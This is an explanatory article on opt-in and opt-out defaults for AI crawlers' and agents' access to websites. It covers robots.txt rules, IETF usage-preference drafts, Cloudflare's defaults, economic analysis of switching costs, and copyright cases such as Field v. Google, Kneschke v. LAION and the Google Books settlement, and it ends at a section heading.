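# Opt-in and opt-out defaults for AI agents' access to websites, accounts and data

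## What an access default is and how a website states one

An access default is the rule that decides whether an automated program may use a website whose owner has expressed no choice. The web has had one since 1994, when Martijn Koster devised robots.txt, a text file in which a website's owner lists what automated visitors may fetch. A site without this file is open to all of them. This suited most people for about thirty years. The visitors were mainly crawlers, programs that collect pages in bulk, and the best-known crawlers belonged to search engines, which sent readers to the sites they had copied. AI developers now run crawlers to collect text for training models, and ordinary people send AI agents to read pages, log in to accounts and buy things for them. These visitors may not send readers back, so website owners, AI companies and standards engineers have started arguing about what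 to assume when an owner has expressed no choice. Some would allow access unless the owner refuses, while others would require the owner's permission first. Some think that when a person sends an agent, that person's permission is enough, and others think defaults are the wrong tool for the problem.

Three programs might visit a small online lamp shop in one morning: a crawler collecting text to train a language model, a crawler updating a search index, and an agent sent by a customer to buy a lamp. The owner has never written anything about automated visitors and may not know they exist. An access default determines what each program may do when the owner has stated no rules.

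An opt-out rule, or open default, lets all three proceed until the owner refuses, while an opt-in rule, or closed default, keeps all three out until the owner permits them. Under prompted choice, the owner must answer a request for access, so silence counts as neither permission nor refusal. However, people pay less attention to permission requests as the requests multiply, a decline known as consent fatigue.

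A website can have separate rules for reading a page, reusing its content and making a transaction. The training crawler reads the lamp shop's pages and reuses them in a model, while the search crawler reuses them as links and short excerpts. The customer's program is a user-directed agent, meaning an AI system that visits a site or account to do a task for a particular person. After reading the product page, it has to enter an address and pay. The owner might welcome the sale and let the search engine copy everything, but want none of it used in a language model. A mixed-use crawler collects the same pages for both a search index and AI training, so an owner who excludes it to avoid the training may also disappear from search.

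The owner's permission may not be the only one that counts. The customer has authorized the agent and perhaps given it a password. The company whose software runs the shop has its own terms. The pages also contain other people's material, such as a photographer's pictures and customers' reviews. *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) summarizes a September 2024 meeting of AI companies, publishers and engineers called by the Internet Architecture Board, which looks after the internet's long-term technical design. Participants pointed out that the site administrator usually controls robots.txt and may not let the people who made the content express their preferences fully, or at all.

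### What silence means in robots.txt

Suppose that the lamp seller did write a file. Five lines would be enough to treat the two crawlers differently:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /checkout/
Allow: /
User-agent: ExampleTrainer
Disallow: /
```

Each "User-agent" line names a crawler, and the rules beneath it apply to that crawler. The asterisk stands for every crawler that the file does not name. The fourth line names ExampleTrainer, the training crawler, and the rule below it disallows every path that begins with a slash, which is every path on the site. The file does not name the search crawler, so the rules under the asterisk apply to it. When both of those rules match a page, the one with the longer path applies. A page under /checkout/ matches both the "Allow" path, which is one character long, and the "Disallow" path, which is ten, so the search crawler should not fetch it. The page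 of lamps matches only the "Allow" path, so the crawler may fetch it.

Beginners can easily miss that a crawler with its own entry obeys only that entry. If the owner later adds an entry to keep the search crawler away from old stock, the checkout rule stops applying to that crawler unless the owner repeats it there.

But the shop has no robots.txt file. *RFC 9309* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022), which turned the old convention into a formal internet standard, allows access when a site states no applicable rule. If the server replies that the file does not exist, the crawler may fetch anything. If the file exists but has no entry for this crawler and no asterisk entry covering all others, no rules apply. If there is an entry but none of its rules matches the page, the crawler may fetch the page. The exception is when the request for robots.txt produces a server error. The crawler must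 then assume that the whole site is off limits, though after a long outage (for example, 30 days) it may carry on as if there were no file.

Even a carefully written file does not block access. Under the standard, the rules "are not a form of access authorization". Some scrapers ignore them and still receive the page. Listing a private path can backfire, because anyone can read the file and learn that the path exists. Koster and colleagues advise owners who want real control to use a security measure such as a password.

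The file also covers only one of the three acts, fetching. A "Disallow" line cannot express "index this page but do not train on it", so the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, has been drafting an extension. *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026) would add a line such as "Content-Usage: train-ai=n" to robots.txt, for the whole site or for one folder. The existing rules would still govern whether a crawler may collect a page, and the new line would govern what its operator may do with the page afterwards. A later change to the line would not affect copies already collected, and would apply to a page only once the crawler had fetched the new file and then the page again.

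The words that may follow "Content-Usage" come from a companion draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), which distinguishes three uses. AI training means changing the learned parameters of a generative model. AI use means feeding the page to such a model as input when the user did not supply it directly. Search means selecting pages and sending people to them with a link, and excludes writing summaries. An owner can allow each use, disallow it or state no preference, and a program that finds no statement must record the preference as "unknown". Keller and Thomson expressly take no position on how a program should treat an unknown preference. The working group has not reached consensus on the draft, so this may change. As it stands, a file with no statement about fetching or training permits fetching but sets no default for training.

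When an "Allow" and a "Disallow" rule match equally well, robots.txt allows access, but when two statements about usage conflict, Keller and Thomson apply the more restrictive one.

The existing file is of little use for the customer's agent, because its rules apply to paths, whereas an agent clicks buttons and submits forms. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate file for agents, called agent-permissions.json. Each rule permits or forbids an action (reading, clicking, submitting a form) on a particular part of the page. A rule can include conditions, such as a limit of ten clicks an hour or a requirement that a human confirm. The lamp seller could let agents fill a basket but require the customer's approval before payment. As with robots.txt, compliance is voluntary. Marro and colleagues hope that, with such a file in place, website owners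 will block agents that break the rules rather than agents in general.

Robots.txt can't express every limit a website might want to set on agents. In July 2025, according to Modern Retail's *Shopify quietly sets boundaries for AI agents on merchant sites* (2025), a sentence appeared in the robots.txt files of online stores that run on Shopify's software, forbidding "any end-to-end flow that completes payment without a final review step". Although it was worded like a rule, the sentence was a comment, which the format sets aside for human readers. Shopify engineer Ilya Grigorik confirmed that the change neither added nor removed any rules for bots. Robots.txt has no rule for payments, so a comment was about the only way to state the restriction there.

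### Who sets the default

All of the above are preference signals, machine-readable statements of what a party allows. Browser settings used to tell websites not to sell a visitor's data are another kind. A signal's designers can define what its absence means, as Koster and colleagues did, or leave that open. Other people can also define it.

Law can set an access default. Copyright generally requires permission before anyone copies a protected work, and Nottingham and Krishnan's report describes it as a system where the default is effectively opt-in. So although the file convention lets the training crawler fetch the lamp shop's pages, copyright by default requires a license or an exception. The European Union's 2019 copyright directive provides such an exception. It permits text and data mining of works that a person can lawfully access unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved the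 right, so the default is open but a refusal has legal force. The EU's AI Act obliges developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting those reservations.

An intermediary between websites and their visitors can also set an access default. Cloudflare, a network provider, filters traffic for more than a fifth of web domains, which makes it a gatekeeper, a firm that many others must go through. In July 2026, Lee and Becker announced in *Your site, your rules* that, for domains joining from 15 September, Cloudflare would by default block training crawlers and user-directed agents on pages that display ads, but admit search crawlers. Owners can change the setting for each category, and Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots* documentation lists the choices as blocking everywhere, blocking only on pages with ads, or not blocking. Cloudflare enforces these settings by refusing requests,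 which robots.txt cannot do. Under the new defaults, the lamp shop, which presumably shows no ads, would probably have admitted all three programs, while a recipe blog with ads would have turned away the training crawler and the agent.

The July plan was harsher on mixed-use crawlers. At any site that blocked training, Cloudflare would also have blocked Google's, Apple's and Microsoft's crawlers, because they collect for search and training together. On the day this was due to start, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) instead introduced controls, on a model shared with those three companies, that let a site refuse training and stay in search. *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (Southern, 2026) reported that Google and Apple honor the training refusal and that Bing's support for it in robots.txt was still pending. All this took eleven weeks, while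 the IETF drafts that follow up on the 2024 workshop still had no consensus after two years.

The software that runs a site can also provide access instructions on the owner's behalf. According to Shopify's *Customize robots.txt* guide, the company generates a robots.txt file for every store, and an owner who wants a different one must add a template to the store's theme code. Shopify's *agents.md.liquid* page describes a second generated file, with instructions for AI agents on how to browse the store and transact with it. If the lamp seller uses Shopify, the agent will find instructions that the owner may never have seen.

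### When the default makes a difference

If leaving a default took no money or effort, it would hardly matter who set it or where. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) makes the classic version of this argument, using the example of a cattle-raiser whose herd tramples a neighboring farmer's crops. Suppose a third steer would destroy another $3 worth of crops. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for damage, the steer costs him $3. If it does not, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to do without the steer, and he gives up that money if he keeps it. Either way, he keeps the steer only if it is worth the $3 on top of its other costs, so the law affects how money is divided between the two men but not the size of the herd.

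This works only if bargaining takes no time, effort or money, an assumption Coase called very unrealistic. People have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. When the time and expense outweigh the gain from a bargain, the starting rule stays in force even if a different one would bring more total benefit. A few pages about lamps are probably worth very little to an AI developer, and nobody will negotiate a contract over them. Coase also insisted that both sides can be harmed in such cases. Letting the crawler in may hurt the shop, and keeping it out hurts the developer and whoever would have used the model, so harm to one side does not settle who should have the right.

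Leaving an access default is often simpler than negotiating an agreement, because the owner can do it alone by editing a file or a setting. It still has a switching cost, which is the time, money and knowledge needed to leave. A default is sticky if most people keep it and slippery if they are easily moved off it. For a website, leaving a default also takes continuing work. Participants at the 2024 workshop described publishers having to look up how each AI company wants to receive a refusal, then watch for new companies and changed policies.

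Many people will keep whatever default a rule-maker sets, so the rule-maker needs a good way to choose it. *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (Ayres and Gertner, 1989), which is about the terms that courts supply when a contract leaves them out, discusses two approaches that carry over well to access defaults. One is to choose what most parties would have wanted, which saves most of them the trouble of writing it down. The other is to choose a rule that the better-informed party will dislike, so that this party has to reveal useful information to escape it. Ayres and Gertner called this a penalty default. Their best-known illustration is an English case of 1854 about a mill that stood idle because a carrier was late with a broken crankshaft. The carrier did not have to pay for losses it could not have foreseen, so a miller with unusually much at stake has a reason to say so in advance.

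Cloudflare's July announcement contains both kinds of default. Open access for search rests on a guess at what most site owners would choose. Lee and Becker defend it as being in most owners' interest, and they treat an ad as evidence that the owner wanted a human to see the page. The clause on mixed-use crawlers was closer to a penalty default. A crawler's operator knows how the pages will be used and the owner does not, so the threat of losing access was meant to push operators into running a separate crawler for each purpose. Owners arguably know best what their own pages are worth and so should bear the burden of refusing, but that argument is weaker for owners who don't know there is anything to refuse.

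Which default is better for website owners can depend on the cost of switching. Suppose access by AI crawlers would cost 300 websites $50 each and earn another 700 websites $5 each, and leaving the default costs $20. Under an open default, the 300 harmed owners would each pay $20 to avoid losing $50, so together they would be $6,000 worse off than if they could choose for free. Under a closed default, the other 700 would not spend $20 to gain $5, so together they would forgo $3,500. The closed default would therefore cost owners less overall, although most of them want to allow access.

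If leaving a default costs $2 instead, the 300 pay $600 in total to leave an open one. The 700 find it worth paying to leave a closed one and pay $1,400 in total, which reverses the ranking.

| Cost of leaving the default | Owners' loss, open default | Owners' loss, closed default |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $2 | $600 | $1,400 |
| $20 | $6,000 | $3,500 |
| $60 | $15,000 | $3,500 |

If leaving a default costs c dollars, the open default costs owners 300 × c or 300 × $50 in total, whichever is smaller, and the closed default costs them 700 × c or 700 × $5, whichever is smaller. The open default is cheaper for owners when c is below about $11.70, and the closed default is cheaper above that. The row of zeros is Coase's frictionless world, where leaving a default costs nothing. Prompted choice requires every owner to answer. If answering takes $2 worth of attention, the total is $2,000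 whatever it costs to leave a default. That is more than either default costs in the $2 row and less than either costs in the $20 row.

The sum includes only owners, but developers and their users also gain from access. At a switching cost of $20, 700 sites end up open under the open default and none under the closed default, but the closed default costs owners $2,500 less. If access to each of those 700 sites is worth more than about $3.60 to developers and users together, the open default is better overall. At a switching cost of $2, the same 700 sites end up open under either default, so this gain doesn't affect the comparison.

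It also assumes that everyone who would profit from switching does switch. Suppose half of each group never does, because they have not heard of the setting or never get round to it. Even if switching costs only $2, the open default then leaves 150 owners losing $50 each and costs $7,800 in all, compared with $2,450 for the closed default. Owners who do switch may still lose part of the $50, because under the rule that Illyes and Thomson propose, a refusal does not apply to pages that a crawler has already collected.

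## The case for access unless a site refuses

Defenders of an open default think that most owners lose less from access than that example implies, and that everyone else gains more. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US technology policy think tank, made this case in *Welcome, All Web Crawlers* (June 2025), which presents its new robots.txt file. The file invites 18 AI crawlers and agents by name to fetch anything on the site, under the comment "All bots are welcome. Train free or die." Crawlers are already allowed on a site with no robots.txt file, so the new file gave them no extra permission. FAI wanted to state its consent publicly, and it quoted Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web: "When you put information on the web, you are sharing it with everybody."

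Supporters of access by default argue that a person who publishes a page without a password or paywall is inviting anyone to read it, including programs. Developers cannot ask each owner for permission, because frontier models need billions of inputs, according to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Supporters also argue that most owners lose little, since a single page barely changes a model trained on billions. Google told the UK government that its models are "not databases or information retrieval systems" but networks of learned relationships. Owners who object can refuse with two lines of text. If silence counted as refusal, developers would have to buy the data they now collect, which large firms can afford but start-ups often cannot.

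Some people who dislike crawlers still prefer an opt-out rule. The web designer Jeffrey Zeldman, in *Your opt-innie wants to talk to your opt-outtie*, admits that opt-in feels better but calls it "basically performative" when website owners have no control over the scrapers. A posted refusal at least gives a company's lawyers a reason to worry about ignoring it. This is a good reason to post refusals but a weaker reason to treat sites without one as open, because where copyright law already requires permission, an owner can sue without having posted anything.

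### When silence counts as a license

US courts considered the invitation argument in a dispute about search engines. In 2004 Blake Field, a lawyer, posted 51 pieces of his own writing on a website. Google indexed them and, as it then did for most pages, offered readers a "Cached" link to its stored copy. Site owners could prevent the link from appearing by adding a no-archive tag, a short instruction in the page's code. Field knew about the tag, left it out, and sued Google for $2.55 million.

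In *Field v. Google* (2006), a federal court in Nevada ruled for Google on several grounds, including implied license and fair use. An implied license is permission that a court infers from someone's conduct. The court found that Field had granted one because he knew how Google would use his pages and how to stop it, but chose not to stop it. Fair use is the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission. The judge also accepted that a search engine could not personally ask every website owner for permission.

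The facts of *Field v. Google* strongly favored Google, since the judge concluded that Field had set out to manufacture a claim. His silence could be read as permission because he knew exactly what it would lead to. The lamp seller, who has never heard of robots.txt, doesn't know this, and courts have not always inferred a license from silence. In *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), Meltwater had scraped news sites and sold excerpts to its customers. It argued that sites without a robots.txt refusal had licensed the copying. The New York judge replied that this would shift the burden from the copier to the owner, and that a missing file is no evidence of an agreement about how much a crawler's operator may copy.

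### When the law permits copying without consent

Article 4 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive allows copying for text and data mining, a form of automated analysis, unless the owner has reserved the right. Permission therefore doesn't depend on guessing what a silent owner would want. For online content, the reservation has to be machine-readable. The miner may keep its copies only for as long as the mining requires.

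A separate provision, Article 3, covers research organizations mining for scientific purposes, and owners cannot opt out of it. So silence, and even refusal, can have quite different effects depending on the legal basis for the copying:

| Legal basis | If the owner is silent | If the owner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| US implied license | Copying is lawful if the owner's conduct shows consent | No license |
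| US fair use | Copying is lawful if a court finds it fair | The same |
| EU Article 4 (anyone) | Copying for data mining is lawful | The miner needs a license, provided the refusal has the right form |
| EU Article 3 (research organizations) | Copying for scientific research is lawful | The same |
| UK law, commercial training | The developer needs a license | The same |

These rules all concern copying and don't settle whether a customer's agent may log in to an account or pay for a lamp.

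A central question in a Hamburg case was whether a refusal had the right form. Robert Kneschke, a photographer, offered pictures through a stock photo agency whose website prohibited automated downloading. LAION, a German non-profit, downloaded one of them in 2021. According to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*, LAION was building a public dataset of more than 5.85 billion pairs of images and text for training AI. The dataset contains links rather than pictures, but LAION had to copy each picture to check that it matched its description. Kneschke sued over that copy.

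The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION in 2024 under the research exception, but doubted that the general exception applied. According to *Landmark Court Decision in the EU*, the judges thought the agency could make a reservation and Kneschke could rely on it. They also leaned towards treating a reservation written in ordinary language as machine-readable, since modern AI can understand it.

In December 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Hamburg also ruled for LAION, but took the opposite view of the agency's sentence. Hannes Snellman's *Text and Data Mining for AI Training* explains that the court required a refusal that machines can interpret as well as detect, and Kneschke had not shown that machines could do this in 2021. The court therefore held that the general exception applied too. It did not decide whether the exception also covers the later training of a generative model. The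 case is now before Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

The year in which the copying took place may have decided this point. According to Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2*, a court might well reach a different result for copying done in 2025, because language models can now extract meaning from ordinary prose. A machine would still have to decide what the prose covers, though. The agency's terms did not mention data mining by name, so a reader had to work out whether they excluded it.

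The EU's AI Act obliges developers to have a policy for respecting rightsholders' reservations. The practical details are in a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers who sign its copyright chapter promise to use crawlers that read and follow robots.txt, and to comply with other machine-readable refusals that are technically workable and widely adopted, such as metadata attached to a file. They also promise not to circumvent paywalls, to avoid sites that authorities recognize as persistent commercial pirates, to reduce the risk of infringing output, and to give rightsholders a contact for complaints. Signatories that run search engines are only encouraged to ensure that refusing training does not harm a site's place in search. Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security.

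### The first case at the EU's highest court

The Court of Justice of the European Union has not yet ruled on how any of this applies to generative AI. In its first case on the subject, *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher says that Google's Gemini chatbot reused articles from its site about Lake Balaton, including one about the singer Kozsó's wish to bring dolphins to the lake. The site is funded by advertising and has no paywall.

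In November 2026 the court received advice from one of its advocates general, independent advisers whose opinions do not bind the judges. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, considered the questions about training hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained on these articles. He answered them anyway, warning that some of his views on such points were provisional. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release in Spanish, summarizes his view that the data mining exception, as a rule, allows developers to train language models on protected works.

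Szpunar was less permissive about chatbot answers that draw on pages fetched to reply to a user. Google argued that a publisher who leaves articles freely accessible has implicitly licensed this use, which is close to the reasoning in *Field*. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, reports that Szpunar rejected the argument. His reason, as quoted by Schrepel (2026) in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, was that Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot, so a site that blocks them may suffer in search results. A publisher who allows the bots in order to appear in search has therefore not necessarily agreed to the chatbot's use of its articles.

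Szpunar would still leave chatbots a lot of room, since anyone may repeat an article's facts. Under his test, a provider infringes the publisher's right if its chatbot gets around an effective technical barrier, or if the answer copies the article's expression so recognizably that the user no longer needs the original. The dolphin summary probably doesn't infringe, partly because Gemini described a special 25-by-15-meter pool that wasn't in the article.

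If the judges agree with him, AI training in the EU will be allowed by default, without presuming anyone's consent. Publishers could opt out, and even those that didn't would keep some protection against answers that closely copy their work.

### Britain's abandoned proposal

The UK considered a similar rule but backed away from it. UK copyright law has a data mining exception only for non-commercial research, so commercial developers generally need a license to copy protected works there. On 17 December 2024 the government opened a consultation on four options: leaving the law alone, requiring licenses in all cases, creating a broad exception with no right to refuse, or creating a broad exception with an opt-out and transparency rules. The government preferred the last option.

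The consultation closed on 25 February 2025 with 11,520 responses, and most respondents rejected the preferred option. Creative workers and companies feared competition from models trained on their work without payment, and thought opting out would be impractical. Some AI developers and researchers objected that the proposal would still be stricter than the rules in other countries, so it would not attract AI training to Britain. These responses are a poor guide to what the average website owner wants, because most reflected the views of rightsholders and many repeated or built on template letters.

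In March 2026 the UK government announced that it no longer preferred the opt-out exception, citing the consultation, gaps in the evidence and the pace of change abroad. It has not chosen a replacement. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, noted that the government was no longer proposing any copyright exception for AI training, though Osborne Clarke's *Opted out* (2026) describes all the options as still open.

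By autumn it was unclear who in the government was responsible for AI and copyright. In the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), a letter of 13 October, the committee chair Caroline Dinenage asked the minister for creative industries to clarify this, and added that the government had yet to say what regulatory action it would take. The idea of an exception with an opt-out has survived elsewhere. A week later, IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) reported on a leaked Australian plan for one.

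### How well the argument holds up

The argument that an open page invites machines is stronger for reading than for reuse. A shop that puts its lamps on a public page clearly wants people to see them, and may not care whether a browser or an agent fetches the page. But that doesn't mean the owner wants the photographs in a training set. Robots.txt makes this difference hard to see, because a site that only wants to be found in search can have the same file as one that welcomes every use. The usage preferences that Keller and Thomson have drafted would let owners allow some uses and refuse others, but only if the owners state their preferences.

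Individual negotiation is impossible at this scale, since spending one minute on each of LAION's 5.85 billion pairs would take more than 11,000 years. But a well-behaved crawler already requests robots.txt from every site it visits, and it could check there for permission as easily as it checks for a refusal. Under an opt-in rule, most owners would never write that permission. So the premise is mostly about owners' inattention, and owners who are too inattentive to grant permission they would happily give are probably also too inattentive to refuse access they would dislike.

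Developers can also get permission in bulk. Reddit, for example, has agreements that let Google and OpenAI train on its users' posts. This helps developers more than authors, since the platform makes the deal and its opt-out may not be easy for authors to use. The Creators' Rights Alliance, which represents writers, illustrators and photographers among others, told the UK government that few licensing deals benefit individual creators and that any payments will be very small.

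How much most owners lose depends on how their pages are used. A single page about lamps has almost no influence on a language model, and its owner would probably never notice that a developer had trained on it. But when a chatbot answers a question about Lake Balaton, the local news site may lose a visit, and it depends on visits. Nottingham and Krishnan report that participants at the Internet Architecture Board's 2024 workshop feared AI would come between publishers and their customers.

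Measurements of such losses are scarce. Schrepel counted 34 statements about the market in Szpunar's opinion and found that 18 cite no source, including the statement that chatbot answers may help the press rather than replace it.

If each owner loses little from access, developers would also lose little from each refusal. One AI vendor at the workshop seemed unconcerned about refusals, saying that "there are plenty of tokens available" for training even if many people opt out. But the vendor was describing a web that is open by default. A closed default would also exclude every site whose owner never answers, which could be most sites.

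The worry that a closed web favors rich firms has some support. The UK government observed that large developers can more easily train in countries with looser laws, while small firms may lack the resources to find out what those laws require. A national rule requiring permission might therefore leave the biggest models unaffected and mainly burden local start-ups. But an open default also helps incumbents. Publishers who want to appear in Google's search results have a reason to admit its crawler, but no such reason to admit a new AI company's. Schrepel argues that a publisher that blocks the chatbot risks losing its search traffic, while a chatbot provider that loses one publisher can use another. Cloudflare's September controls reduced that risk for publishers that refuse training, at least with Google and Apple.

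### Is it really cheap to refuse?

The last premise, that objectors can easily say so, is the most doubtful, and FAI is among those who doubt it. FAI itself welcomes every crawler, but it argues that others have no uniform or workable way to opt out. Developers have no central record of who owns what or who has refused, and they cannot be sure that a refused work is not already in their data. FAI wants these technical and policy questions answered before any law establishes opt-outs, and it would let people's differing preferences guide the technical solutions. It prefers broad fair use, under which developers would not need the owner's agreement.

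One difficulty is that a refusal on one site doesn't cover copies on other sites. Suppose the photographer who took the lamp seller's pictures refuses AI training on her own website. Her robots.txt has no effect on the lamp seller's site, where a crawler can collect the same pictures. She could embed the refusal in the image files, but Nottingham and Krishnan report that people routinely strip such metadata to make files smaller or protect privacy. Plain text has no place for embedded metadata. A registry could use digital fingerprints to recognize works wherever they appear. This works tolerably well for commercial music, but attempts to apply it to the whole internet have run into problems.

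European law partly helps the photographer. Article 4 covers only works to which the miner has lawful access, so it should not excuse copying from a pirate site. If the lamp seller had refused data mining, the first Hamburg court's reasoning suggests that she could rely on that refusal, as Kneschke could rely on his agency's. But if the lamp seller has said nothing, then under that reasoning she has no refusal to rely on where the crawler finds her work.

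Late refusals are another difficulty, because an owner who refuses today can keep a page out of future collections but not out of a model already trained. Defenders of an open default can reply that developers replace their models often, so a refusal should take effect with the next generation. That works only if the developer discards its old copies of the page. Article 4 gives this reply some support by letting developers keep copies only as long as necessary, but it is unclear how long that is for a company that is always training another model.

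The hardest cases are owners who are silent because they don't know they have a choice to make. Some workshop participants thought this made opt-out regimes "stickier", since pages written before their authors had heard of language models become available for uses nobody foresaw. Kneschke's picture was in this position in 2021, except that his agency had objected to automated downloading in general. If the agency had said nothing, few people would have read its silence as a considered view on generative AI.

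One reasonable reply is that Article 4 does not treat silence as consent, so ignorance doesn't undermine its logic as it undermines that of an implied license. The EU has judged mining useful enough to allow until someone objects, much as copyright law lets people quote a book without asking its author. This position is coherent, but it makes the ability to object more important, because a right to refuse is of little use to people who have never heard of it or whose refusal a court finds to be in the wrong form.

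The other reply is that a closed default would also go against the wishes of some owners who had never heard of the setting, because they would gladly share their pages with AI developers or enjoy being cited in a chatbot's answers. This argument is strongest for abandoned pages, such as old hobby sites and forums whose administrators left years ago. Nobody will answer a request to use them, so under an opt-in rule they would stay closed until their copyright expired, and few have an owner who still depends on the visitors.

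## The case for permission before access

Under a closed default, an abandoned forum stays closed to AI agents because nobody is left to grant permission. People who favor permission first accept such losses because they think whoever wants to use something should have to ask. Copyright generally works this way already. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (May 2025), the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that making owners opt out is inconsistent with the basic principle that uses covered by copyright need consent.

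That principle is more recent than it may seem. Until Congress made renewal automatic in 1992, owners of older American works had to renew the copyright partway through its term or lose it. The principle also has limits. The Copyright Office expects courts to find that some AI training is fair use, and an agent that checks a lamp's price and places an order copies almost nothing that copyright protects. Property is probably a closer comparison for agents. People need permission to use a shop's storeroom, even if the door has no sign, but customers can enter the shop without asking. A public web page could be compared to either, so legal custom alone is not enough to justify requiring permission.

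### Why a late refusal may not help

Dominique Hazaël-Massieux of the World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards, argues in *Managing exposure of Web content to AI systems* (2024) that an opt-out file such as robots.txt is a poor fit for AI training. A search company usually keeps its crawled pages private and in one place and updates them regularly, so it can drop a site whose owner later opts out. AI developers often train on public collections such as Common Crawl, a free archive of crawled pages, and nobody controls all the copies once people have downloaded them. It is also essentially impossible to remove one site's content reliably from a model that has already trained on it.

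In the earlier example of 1,000 websites, crawler access would cost 300 owners $50 each and earn the other 700 owners $5 each. Suppose these amounts build up evenly over ten years, and every owner discovers the setting after three years and can then change it for free. Under a closed default, the 700 miss three years of gains, worth $1,050 in total. Under an open default, the 300 lose a total of $4,500 if refusing ends the harm at once, and the full $15,000 if refusing changes nothing.

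If a fraction r of the later harm continues even after the 300 owners refuse access, they lose $4,500 + $10,500 × r. For a search index, r is close to zero. The closed default costs $1,050 whatever r is, because an owner can let a crawler in later.

For language models, r is probably well below 1, since developers keep replacing their models. But a new developer can train on a public copy of the data made before the refusal. The design of the dataset matters too. LAION's dataset contains links to images, so a photographer who takes a picture offline keeps it from anyone who follows the link afterwards. Other uses are much easier to reverse. A chatbot that fetches pages to answer questions can stop fetching one tomorrow, and a shop can usually cancel an agent's order.

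Waiting for permission can also do permanent damage. If a website disappears before an archive gets permission to crawl it, the archive can no longer save its pages.

### Who should have to speak up

A website owner can't object to a crawler they have never heard of. The Copyright Clearance Center, which sells licenses on behalf of publishers, told the Copyright Office that only those making the copies know what they are copying. A developer knows which sites its crawler has visited and how the pages will be used. To learn which crawlers have visited, an owner would have to study the server's records and look up each crawler's name, and even then they wouldn't know who else receives the pages. The National Writers Union said that people who are unfamiliar with digital technology or have certain impairments may be unable to use technical opt-out flags.

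Suppose 50 developers collect pages from a million sites, and each has its own procedure for refusals. An owner who wants to keep them all out must follow 50 procedures. Under a closed default, that owner doesn't have to do anything, and each developer can publish one statement for all owners explaining what it collects and why. The closed default would then be a penalty default in Ayres and Gertner's sense, meaning one that gives the better-informed party a reason to disclose what it knows.

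Owners know best whether they object to access, so the case for requiring developers to ask first depends on refusal being hard. An open default would be easier to defend if owners could refuse every developer at once in a simple, well-known way. The Copyright Office said that any opt-out would have to work for people without legal or technical expertise, and that honoring robots.txt would not be enough.

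### The Google Books settlement

In 2004 Google announced agreements with several major research libraries to scan their collections. It went on to scan more than 12 million books and let people search them online and see short excerpts. Millions of the books were still under copyright, and Google had not asked the owners for permission. Authors and publishers sued in 2005, and Google argued that its copying was fair use. In 2008 the two sides proposed a settlement, which they amended in 2009 after hundreds of objections.

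The amended settlement would have let Google go far beyond snippets. Google could have sold subscriptions to the whole database, access to individual books and advertising on their pages, paying the owners 63% of the revenue. It would have needed express permission to display a book that was still on sale, but could have displayed an out-of-print book until the owner told it to stop. These defaults were a reasonable guess at what most owners would want, since an out-of-print book usually earns its author nothing.

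A new Book Rights Registry would have looked for missing owners and held their money. After five years it could have spent some of the unclaimed money on the search, and after ten years it could have given unclaimed money to literary charities. An independent fiduciary would have made some decisions for missing owners, including about prices. An owner who turned up later could have had a scanned book removed within 30 days.

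The settlement needed a court's approval because it would have bound every copyright owner in the class who did not opt out. In March 2011 Judge Denny Chin rejected it in *Authors Guild v. Google* (Chin, 2011). He found that most of the usual tests favored the deal, including the fairness of the negotiations and the size of the payments, but he was troubled by its treatment of people who never responded. In an ordinary class action, such people give up claims for past harm. Under this settlement, they would also have granted Google a license to use their work in future, "by their silence". Chin thought it incongruous with copyright to make owners come forward when Google had copied their books without asking.

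The lawyers had sent more than 1.26 million notices in 36 languages, which Chin accepted as adequate. He still expected that many authors would not know to come forward, including some whose books Google would not scan for years. Chin and the plaintiffs disagreed about what to infer from the silence of class members who did not respond. The plaintiffs argued that there were few objections for a class of hundreds of thousands or millions, whereas Chin called the number of opt-outs, about 6,800, extremely high.

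One woman wrote to the court about *Dust and Snow*, a memoir her grandfather self-published in 1988. After he died, his three daughters inherited the copyright. She expected Google to fail to find the publisher and treat the book as an orphan, a work whose owner nobody can find, although the family knew who owned it. Chin pointed out that the parties to the deal had little incentive to find such owners, because fewer opt-outs would leave Google more unclaimed books to sell.

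He also objected that the lawsuit concerned snippets, while the settlement would have let Google sell whole books. Google's own lawyer acknowledged that the company would not have tried to defend such sales. Only Google would have received this license, giving it an advantage over competitors that had asked for permission when it had not. Congress had considered but not passed bills on orphan works in 2006 and 2008, and Chin thought Congress, not private companies, should decide who looks after such books.

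He ended by agreeing with the Justice Department and other objectors that an opt-in settlement would ease many of the concerns, and he urged the parties to consider one. The Washington Legal Foundation (2011), which had opposed the settlement, recalled that Google had shown "great antipathy" to an opt-in version at the hearing. Google probably objected because an opt-in settlement would have excluded the unclaimed books, which no competitor could safely sell.

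In the same lawsuit, Chin ruled in 2013 that Google's scanning and snippets were fair use, and an appeals court agreed in 2015. Google needed no permission to make the books searchable, but it could not treat silence as permission to sell them. Chin's 2011 decision gives only limited support to a closed default because he left orphan works to Congress. He objected to companies creating an open default through a private settlement, but a legislature might still choose one.

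### Publishers and governments that want consent

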